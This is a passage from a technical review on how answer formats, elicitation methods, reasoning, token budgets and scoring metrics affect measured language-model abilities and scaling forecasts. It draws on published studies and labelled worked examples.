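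The options probably explain much of this difference. The researchers picked wrong answers at random from the same set of facts, so a question about France might offer Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia. A model that links Hanoi with Vietnam, Brasília with Brazil and Sofia with Bulgaria can find the answer by elimination, without having learned the capital of France. A correction for guessing does not remove this advantage, because the model is using knowledge of other facts.

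A model can even get better at choosing correct answers about facts that were not in its training data. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other authors from the same set, which was created after Phi-1.5 was released. The model must have learned patterns that distinguish the right options from the wrong ones. A gain after practice on one dataset can therefore come from that dataset's quirks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduced this risk for MMLU by taking their practice questions from other benchmarks.

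Choosing an answer can also be harder than writing one. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, including dialogues, reading questions and summaries. Each model wrote answers, which human judges marked, and chose answers from a list. To score human writing, the judges marked the human-written answers already in the datasets. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but trailed them at choosing.

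GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the other summaries were plainly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate even then. In a separate test, both models often failed questions about passages they had just written.

West and colleagues argue that a model's ability to produce good text may not depend on understanding it, because training directly rewards producing text. In people, understanding usually comes first. West and colleagues also expect a wider gap between the two abilities in weaker models, and GPT-3.5 often showed a wider gap than GPT-4. If they are right, forced choice could sometimes hide a small model's ability.

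The two scores measure slightly different things, though. A judge can accept many different summaries, while the choice task has one right answer, which may depend on a single false detail. A model can write an acceptable summary and still be unable to spot a subtle error in someone else's. The comparison with people is interesting, but it doesn't show that both tasks draw on the same ability and that writing reveals it better.

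### The dispute over grammatical knowledge

Researchers disagree about which measure shows grammatical ability. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct, testing each model ten times on each sentence. The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered yes 75% of the time, and none of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers to the same sentence changed from one attempt to the next in roughly a fifth of cases.

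Dentella and colleagues reason that anyone who has learned a rule applies it consistently. An English speaker who says "I ate an apple" also rejects "I eated an apple" every time, apart from lapses caused by tiredness or distraction, which don't affect a program. Some of the models' inconsistency may arise because the software, at its default settings, picks tokens partly at random. But the pattern of errors was much the same when the researchers counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

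Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They instead compared the probabilities a model gave to paired sentences that differed only in the grammatical feature under test. Two of the three models were available for this test, and both gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability nearly every time on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people also did no better than chance. The higher a sentence's probability was relative to that of its pair, the more likely people had been to accept it.

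In their reply, Hu and colleagues also criticized the original comparison because people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When the models were given the same instructions as the people, the two older models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argued that if probability shows grammatical knowledge, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cutoffs they could find classified only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the models' original answers. They also pointed out that more than half of the sentences in the new test were new, and that the marking had accepted some odd answers. One model received a mark for replying "I will be meeting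 with John and Karen C" because the final C was the code for "correct".

#### Why a cutoff fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the failure of the cutoff with a simple theory. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, and on whether they make a mistake in doing so. Approximately:

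log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(message) + log e

Here e is roughly the chance of making that mistake. Both sentences in a matched pair have the same message, so its probability cancels when they are compared and only the effect of the mistake remains. When the sentences are unrelated, the difference in probability between their messages can outweigh that effect. Suppose e is one in a thousand, a common message has a probability of 10⁻¹² and a rare one 10⁻¹⁸. The common message with a mistake then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times that of the rare message without one. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

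The theory predicts that a cutoff score will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, even for a model that has learned the grammar. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English datasets and randomly paired grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. With GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, the grammatical sentence scored higher at most 75% of the time under any of five scoring methods, compared with about 80% for the original pairs.

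This greatly weakens the objection that overlapping probabilities prove a model doesn't know grammar. It remains unclear whether a model can judge if a single sentence is grammatical, as people can.

#### Reading grammar from the hidden state

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tried a third measure, which needs neither a question nor a partner sentence. They subtracted the average hidden state after ungrammatical sentences from the average after grammatical ones. This gives a direction, and a probe can classify any new sentence by where its hidden state falls along it. They tested 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, all of which scored above chance by direct probability measurement.

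The researchers built the probe from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of BLiMP sentences. They counted it as working on a set if it beat a probe with scrambled labels by a clear margin, which is a low bar. It worked on 13% of the sets in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94% in Qwen3-14B. In the five strongest models, successful probes used one fixed cutoff to classify single English sentences and were right about 67% of the time, which is far from perfect.

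When Li and Kim built the probe from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model, so it was not simply measuring probability. A direction taken from one grammatical construction also often worked on others, more so in larger models. This supports the idea that models represent grammaticality in general, and not just a separate pattern for each construction.

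The measures still disagree in ways that depend on size. On matched pairs, the probe trailed direct probability measurement by up to 13 points in small models and led it by up to 7 in large ones. Grammar therefore appears to improve more with size when measured by the probe than by probability. The probe scored higher on some constructions in nearly every model, and probability measurement scored higher on others. Li and Kim did not test whether the models use this grammatical information when they write.

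The evidence favors Hu's side on whether these models had learned the distinctions, since they could hardly have preferred the right sentence so consistently without learning them. *Language Models as Models of Language*, a 2024 review, likewise argues that the sentence-pair results strongly qualify the earlier negative findings. Dentella's side is right that the older models could not reliably report those distinctions when asked, which a model must also do if it is to proofread by answering questions.

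### What "latent competence" can still mean

These results are consistent with a broad definition of latent competence as whatever a model has learned that bears on a question, because that definition doesn't require everything relevant to be in one place. Measuring latent competence requires a more specific definition, and there are at least three ways to make it more specific.

One option is to treat the hidden ability as a *common cause*, a single quantity that raises a model's scores in every format. This is the strongest meaning and the easiest to prove wrong. It predicts that models, or facts, that do well in one format will do well in the others once each format's difficulty is taken into account. The interaction Elhelo and colleagues found is evidence against a strict version of this prediction for individual facts. For whole benchmarks, a common cause may still be a good approximation,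 because effects that raise scores on one fact and lower them on another tend to cancel out in an average.

Latent competence can also mean the *best score over a stated set of formats*. This is close to Gu and colleagues' advice to run both cloze and letter formats and report the higher score. It requires no assumption about what lies behind the scores. The tester has to name the formats, because adding one can raise the best score but never lower it, and has to correct for guessing. The invented scores below show why.

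| Format | Model A: raw, corrected | Model B: raw, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 80%, 60% | 70%, 40% |
| Four options | 40%, 20% | 70%, 60% |
| Written answer | 50%, 50% | 45%, 45% |

The correction for guessing is (score − chance) / (1 − chance). Model A's best raw score is 80% and model B's is 70%. After the correction, both have a best score of 60%, though in different formats. The correction removes only the effect of blind guessing, so clues in the options could still inflate either figure.

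The most cautious meaning of ability is a *profile*, the full set of scores across formats. It would show that model A is weak with four options and that the two models write answers about equally well, which can't be seen from the best score alone. A profile gives no overall ranking, but it keeps the information a user needs, such as the written scores for someone who wants written answers.

A profile can cover abilities as well as formats. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for ten abilities, found the parameters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that mattered most for each ability, and set them to zero. They then measured how much of its above-chance score the model lost on each of ten benchmarks. Most benchmarks depended on several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depended more on recalling facts and on understanding how things in a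 text relate than on quantitative reasoning. However, all the ability questions had four options, so some of the parameters set to zero may serve the multiple-choice format instead of the ability.

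## Bringing hidden ability out, from small models to the frontier

A language model's scores in different formats show how well it does in each, but not how much better it could do with worked examples, a little more training, time to reason, or tools.

### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation brings out ability that a model already has, while *teaching* adds ability that it lacks. The difference is clearest for facts. Suppose a model can't name the band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but gives the right answer, Oasis, after practice on questions about other bands. The practice can't have supplied the fact. With a skill such as arithmetic, practice and test questions call for the same method, so the practice may have taught that method.

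One way around this problem is to make the change to the model too small to contain the skill. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts up to billions of parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues trained far fewer, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

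At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. That is very little room for a new skill, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Half the gap was the most recovered by training so few parameters, and the typical result was lower. The share recovered followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across model sizes and families.

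### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. Before the model learns from an example, they record how many bits the right answer costs, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it. After training, they measure the average cost of an answer to new questions. For n training examples:

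excess description length = total cost of the n training answers − n × average cost of a new answer

Two hypothetical models show how this works. Both start by guessing among four letters, so the right one takes 2 bits to encode. After training, both give the right letter a probability of 0.9 on new questions, which reduces this to 0.15 bits. The first model reaches that probability after a single example. If it trains on eight, the answers take 2 + 7 × 0.15 = 3.05 bits to encode, and subtracting 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 leaves an excess of 1.85 bits. The second model improves slowly over 1,000 examples, averaging 1 bit per answer, so its excess is 1,000 − 150 = 850 bits. Tests before and after training would give the two models the same scores, but the second took in about 460 times as much information.

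A single example can help so much because it may show the model what the task is. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can produce all three needs only one example to learn which kind of answer to give.

Elicitation and teaching should also differ as the training set grows. In elicitation, the excess per example falls steadily because later examples add little. In teaching, it may rise at first. If a task has ten parts and the model must see all of them, covering them takes about 29 random examples on average, and the later examples can be worth more than the early ones.

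The follow-up, *Bits That Count*, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. When Donoway and colleagues first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, the models needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn a later task. In another control, they shuffled the training answers, and the excess fell to nearly zero, as expected when there is nothing to learn.

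A small excess does not prove hidden ability, because a model can learn some simple new rules quickly. For example, it could learn to give the letter after the right one from very few examples, even if it had never done so before. Models also learn answer formats quickly, which can cause a burst of progress early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also depends on the training method, so it is comparable between models only if they are trained in the same way.

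### Larger models need a smaller push

The patterns in excess description length held for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. That makes the measure useful at different sizes but doesn't show whether larger models are easier to elicit. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own solutions and training favors those with the right final answer. Their method adjusts a handful of numbers, each controlling a fixed pattern of changes across many of the model's parameters.

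The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The share of the gap recovered is calculated from these averages.

| Numbers trained | 3-billion model | Gap recovered | 7-billion model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | – | 40.3% | – |
| 16 (3B), 13 (7B) | 37.1% | 29% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 252 (3B), 196 (7B) | 45.0% | 80% | 53.2% | 87% |
| All parameters | 48.0% | 100% | 55.2% | 100% |

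Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) gave the larger model two thirds of the improvement it gets from full training, while the smaller model got less than a third of its own from training slightly more parameters. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their fully trained performance on GSM8K.

The exact shares are uncertain because the scores in the first and last rows come from another study. Llama models also needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that the models already had the mathematical knowledge and that training changed the style of their answers, for example by making them longer.

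Random changes to a model's parameters can also bring out hidden ability. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random amounts to all the parameters of Qwen2.5 models and counted how often this raised a score by a given margin. The share of successful changes grew steadily with model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They then generated thousands of changed models, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This did nothing for a model with 0.1 billion parameters and little for one with 0.5 billion, but accuracy rose quickly from about 1.5 billion.

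A random change contains no mathematics, and picking the best of 3,000 adds less than 12 bits of information. The large models must therefore already have been close to better performance. Much of the gain came from format. For the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0% of the questions were newly marked correct only because the answer now appeared in the required form. Another 12.3% went from wrong answers to right ones, and some of those may be due to the voting.

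Small models can seem more or less capable depending on how the tester trains them. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate 29 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved greatly, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. Yet a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained nearly ten points when Morris and colleagues trained their 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning builds on solutions the model can already write, whereas imitation trains it to follow those of a much stronger model. With imitation alone, the 7-billion-parameter model would have seemed to have almost no hidden ability.

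These findings are compatible with the larger demand gaps of small models because they concern different abilities. A small model can know grammar that it fails to show on a prompt a stronger model would handle, and still have very little mathematical reasoning to bring out. It may also need more practice to show the ability it has, as the smaller models did on MMLU in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study.

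### One training recipe at many stages of pretraining

If fine-tuning mainly fixes the format of answers, it should help a half-trained model about as much as a finished one. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on instructions for everyday tasks. The model must write the steps for 7,000 goals, such as selling one's share of a jointly owned apartment, and an answer fails if it contains an error that would keep someone from reaching the goal. One model failed the apartment question because it left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. A smaller language model marks the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges in 80.5% of sampled cases.

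Chang and colleagues took copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining and gave each the same further training. Each copy first learned to imitate sample procedures, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded procedures that passed the marking. Imitation raised every copy's score by 3.4 to 5.4 points. The gain from reinforcement learning rose from 3.6 points for a copy 10% of the way through pretraining to 20.3 for the fully pretrained one.

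The steady gain from imitation is about what one would expect if imitation taught the model the format. Chang and colleagues conclude that the rest depends on what the model learned in pretraining. This is likely, but the growing gain alone doesn't establish it, because the number of points lost to format can also grow as the model learns more. If format hid half of what each copy could do, fixing it would add 5 points for a copy from early in training that could write 10% of the procedures, and 20 points for a fully trained copy that could write 40%.

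Two other facts make this explanation less plausible. Each copy had already been trained by imitation, which should have fixed most formatting problems. And in five Olmo training runs, formatting errors such as the wrong number of steps fell early in pretraining and then leveled off, while the procedures kept improving. Some doubt remains about whether the finished model had more ability to bring out or learned faster. Reinforcement learning works only when the model sometimes succeeds, so a copy that rarely writes a sound procedure has little to learn from.

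A separate experiment shows that memorizing the right text is not enough for a model to write sound procedures. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model further on a set of web pages, repeating some of them up to ten times, and then tested it on procedures taken from those pages. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among at each point, was 10.4 on pages it had not seen in this stage and 1.4 on those repeated ten times, which means it could almost recite the repeated pages. But it wrote sound procedures for only 16.5% of the goals from those pages, compared with 14.0% for the unseen ones.

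### Absent facts and facts out of reach

The same difference between having a text and using it appears with single facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can give it when shown the passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. They count it as *known* if the model can answer four questions without the passage, two in the original direction (such as where Oasis first played) and two in reverse (such as who first played at the Boardwalk). A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts are correct.

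In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their failures involved facts they had encoded. Such failures peaked at 40% of all facts when the models answered immediately and 33% when they could reason first. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

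Hidden knowledge therefore seems to rise and then fall with scale. The smallest model has encoded at most 15% of the facts, so its hidden knowledge cannot exceed that. Larger Gemma models have more hidden knowledge, and the frontier models have somewhat less than those. The k and s arithmetic predicts this shape, since a model must learn something before a test can fail to reveal it. The frontier models differ from Gemma in many ways besides size, so the fall is less certain than the rise.

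The definitions also make the gap look larger. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If every task were equally hard and a model passed each one independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, a gap of 33 points. Real results for one fact are not independent, so this effect must be smaller in practice. Among the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when the questions ran in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A gap remains when each direction is counted separately, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

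The failures are also systematic. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. For nearly every model, reverse questions were harder than direct ones when it had to write the answer, but no harder in multiple choice. The models could recognize the link in both directions, though some of that success may come from ruling out the other options, as with the capitals that Elhelo and colleagues tested.

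### How reasoning helps recall

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, which is surprising because these facts need no chain of deductions. It recovered at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

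Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions, with up to 100 attempts at each question, and the researchers estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts was right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets, often by more at high k, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on the harder set. Reasoning therefore helped the models reach some answers that they had hardly ever produced in repeated attempts without it.

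In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original reasoning's length. Accuracy on a single attempt still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit came partly from the extra computation of processing more tokens. The benefit on the harder set grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never raised accuracy as much as real reasoning did.

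The content of the reasoning matters as well. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts mentioned in the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Recalling related facts seems to make the right one easier to reach, much as a person may remember a name by thinking of where they heard it. However, false facts in the reasoning made a false answer more likely.

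Gekhman and colleagues report that less capable models benefit more from reasoning, but they measure the benefit as a percentage improvement over the score without reasoning. By that measure, a rise from 5% to 10% is twice as large as one from 40% to 60%, although the second adds four times as many correct answers. Because the comparison covers only three models and the measure favors low starting scores, the evidence that less capable models benefit more is only suggestive.

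Even when a model reasons before answering, its score may understate its ability. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions and found that they do not do their best reasoning about facts by default. Telling the models to think step by step helped, as did reinforcement learning on factual questions. Developers usually train reasoning on mathematics and code, which may explain why models use it less effectively to recall facts.

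### Longer tasks and larger budgets

Strong models no longer have much trouble with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Their hardest tests now are long tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. In these tasks the model works as an *agent*, meaning that software runs it in a loop, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. The score then depends on how good that software is and how many tokens the tester pays for.

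The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that success on its cybersecurity tasks rises steadily with the computing budget, and that models solve around 8% of the tasks only with larger budgets. The Decoder reports in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that AISI tested frontier models on seven benchmarks and that more computing raised success rates by up to 25%. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a human expert would take to do it.

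Stronger models gain more from a larger token budget. In tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, a larger budget helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones had begun to level off. A tight budget can therefore make two models seem closer in ability than they are. Suppose that, with unlimited tokens, a weak agent could solve 40 of 100 tasks and a strong one 80, but 5 of the weak agent's successes and 20 of the strong one's need more tokens than the test allows. The agents will score 35 and 60, so a real difference of 40 points will look like 25. A demanding answer format, such as answer letters, can make models seem further apart than they are because it holds weak models back more.

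Testers may have good reasons to limit how many tokens a model can use. AISI estimates *time horizons*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It capped its cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens because, without a cap, the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple agent software understate what models can do. In a separate experiment on a simulated network, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would still improve with more. The capped results can be used to judge which of two models is ahead, but they give only a lower bound on each model's ability.

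The effect of tools and agent software is harder to isolate, because developers improve them at the same time as the models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 2024 work by METR, an organization that tests AI agents, in which how testers brought out a model's ability mattered much more on some tasks than which version of the model they used. The paper also tries to estimate how such losses compound. If a test falls short in nine ways and each cuts the remaining performance by 10%, about 39% is left.

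Their worked example for software engineering gives just 12%, but that figure is weak evidence because it depends on the losses being independent, and several of the comparisons behind it change the model as well as the setting. The tools comparison, for example, keeps the agent software the same but switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, so it mainly compares two models.

### Weak models and missing settings in published research

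*Frontier Lag* is mainly an audit of how academic papers report such tests. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate a language model. They compared models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the papers' models and the best available one grew by about 4 points a year.

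The measured gap depends partly on estimated test dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available report when the tests took place. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful in general, so the true figure for the whole field could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit doesn't show that these conclusions are wrong, since nobody repeated the tests with better models or methods. But a low score from a weak model tested in one simple way is the least informative about what stronger systems can do.

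The papers also tend to leave out settings that readers need to judge the results. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts report whether reasoning was on or off. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on cut the frontier models' failures to recall a fact by more than half.

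## What format effects do to scaling curves and forecasts

Developers test small models to decide how to train large ones, and safety researchers want to know at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Both have to extend a curve beyond the models they can test. If small models fail because of a test's format, the curve starts out nearly flat, and it is hard to predict where it will go.

### Steady learning that looks like a jump

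This table applies the k and s model to five invented language models taking a test with four-option questions. As before, k stands for knowing the answer and s for handling the format, which here is the letter format. None of the language models has trouble with the less demanding format.

| Model, smallest first | k | s | Less demanding format | Letter format | Demand gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
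| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 47.5% | 25.0% | 22.5 points |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 55.0% | 26.5% | 28.5 points |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62.5% | 28.8% | 33.8 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 18.0 points |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 77.5% | 74.9% | 2.6 points |

Knowledge grows by the same amount at every step, but the letter scores barely move at first and then rise sharply. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first three letter scores will predict 32% for the fifth model, which actually scores 75%. Allowing for acceleration doesn't help much. The first two gains are 1.5 and 2.25 points, and if each later gain is also 1.5 times the previous one, the forecast is still only 37%. A straight line through the first three scores in the less demanding format predicts the fifth score exactly.

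Giving partial credit would not smooth the letter curve. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the right letter when it has learned the answer and can handle the format, and otherwise spreads it evenly over the four letters. The average probability of the right letter then equals the accuracy, so both curves have the same jump.

### Other explanations of emergence

#### Harsh metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only when all of them are right, then, assuming errors are independent:

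accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model writes a five-digit sum with one token per digit and gets each digit right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 gives whole-sum accuracies of 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 0.5. A small test makes the rise in accuracy look more sudden, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

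The researchers tested this on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With a larger test, even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy. They also found that over 92% of earlier claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. That share depends partly on how often researchers use those metrics. The arithmetic result is stronger evidence because only the scoring changed.

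#### Competition from wrong options

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when they don't jump suddenly with scale. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, it gets the question right. If it still gives the right option 0.4 but gives one wrong option 0.6, it gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

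"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" covers five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options reduced this share to 40%. Converting the result into right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlations further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore them because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Fluctuations in those probabilities don't cancel out in an average over many questions, since moving probability between two wrong options affects accuracy only when one of them is close to beating the right answer.

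#### Real changes in ability

Some sudden improvements still appear with metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested model checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the right choice and the Brier score all improved suddenly once the training loss fell below a certain level. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used probabilities instead of accuracy.

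This is good evidence that harsh scoring isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that knowledge or reasoning changed suddenly. MMLU usually requires models to answer with a letter, and the five-model example shows that a missing format skill can also produce a jump that remains when answers get partial credit. The ability to answer with letters may itself appear suddenly, as it did on Wiegreffe and colleagues' color questions. In that case the model has really changed, but not in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

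Chance can also produce jumps in a scaling curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that the results of models trained on addition fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. With only one training run at each size, a jump between two sizes could occur just because one run landed in the better cluster.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But pooling models with different training can hide jumps. If each family learns to use answer letters at a different scale, the combined curve will rise gradually even if each family's curve is steep.

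More than one of these explanations can be true of the same benchmark. The next table lists an observation that would favor each.

| Explanation | Observation that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Harsh metric | The same answers improve smoothly with partial credit, and a larger test shows small models above chance |
| Missing format skill | Scores rise smoothly in cloze format, and brief practice on other letter questions moves the jump to smaller models |
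| Competition from wrong options | The right answer's probability rises steadily, but its share among the options fluctuates |
| Real change in the tested ability | The jump comes at the same scale in several formats, with partial credit, and practice in the format doesn't move it |
| Chance | Repeated training runs at one size give both high and low scores |

For MMLU, the smooth cloze scores and the effect of practice in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study favor a missing format skill.

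### Forecasting loss first and accuracy second

The probability of the right answer changes more steadily than accuracy, so a forecaster can predict it first and then convert it to accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did this for two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained small models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using four amounts of text for each size. Training these 16 models took about 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

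For each benchmark, they measured the *task loss*, which is the bits per byte of the right answer. They predicted it from the number of parameters and training tokens, using the same kind of formula that describes a model's overall loss. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the task loss and accuracy of about 1,400 saved copies of the small models. An equivalent way to write it is:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(g(L − m)))

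Here L is the task loss, b is the accuracy of a very weak model, a is the most that accuracy can rise above b, m is the loss at the curve's midpoint and g is the curve's steepness. The forecast for a large model's accuracy is the value of this curve at the model's predicted task loss.

The forecasts were within 2 points for both models on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one. Predicting accuracy directly from parameters and tokens gave average errors of more than 30 points.

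Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss can change the predicted accuracy by several percentage points. Suppose b = 0.25, a = 0.75, g = 10 and m = 0.9. A predicted loss of 0.80 gives an accuracy of 79.8%, but if the true loss is 0.75, the accuracy is 86.3%. Similarly, Bhagia and colleagues overestimated the loss on the ARC benchmarks and so underestimated the accuracy. Their errors also tended to be larger on benchmarks where the loss fluctuated more between saved copies of a small model.

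All these forecasts are for cloze accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues avoided the letter format because models can't use it until they have several billion parameters. Using cloze makes the forecast possible, but the forecast then applies only to that format. For Llama3-70B on MMLU, a perfect forecast of the cloze score would still be 19 points below the letter score.

#### Newer scaling laws

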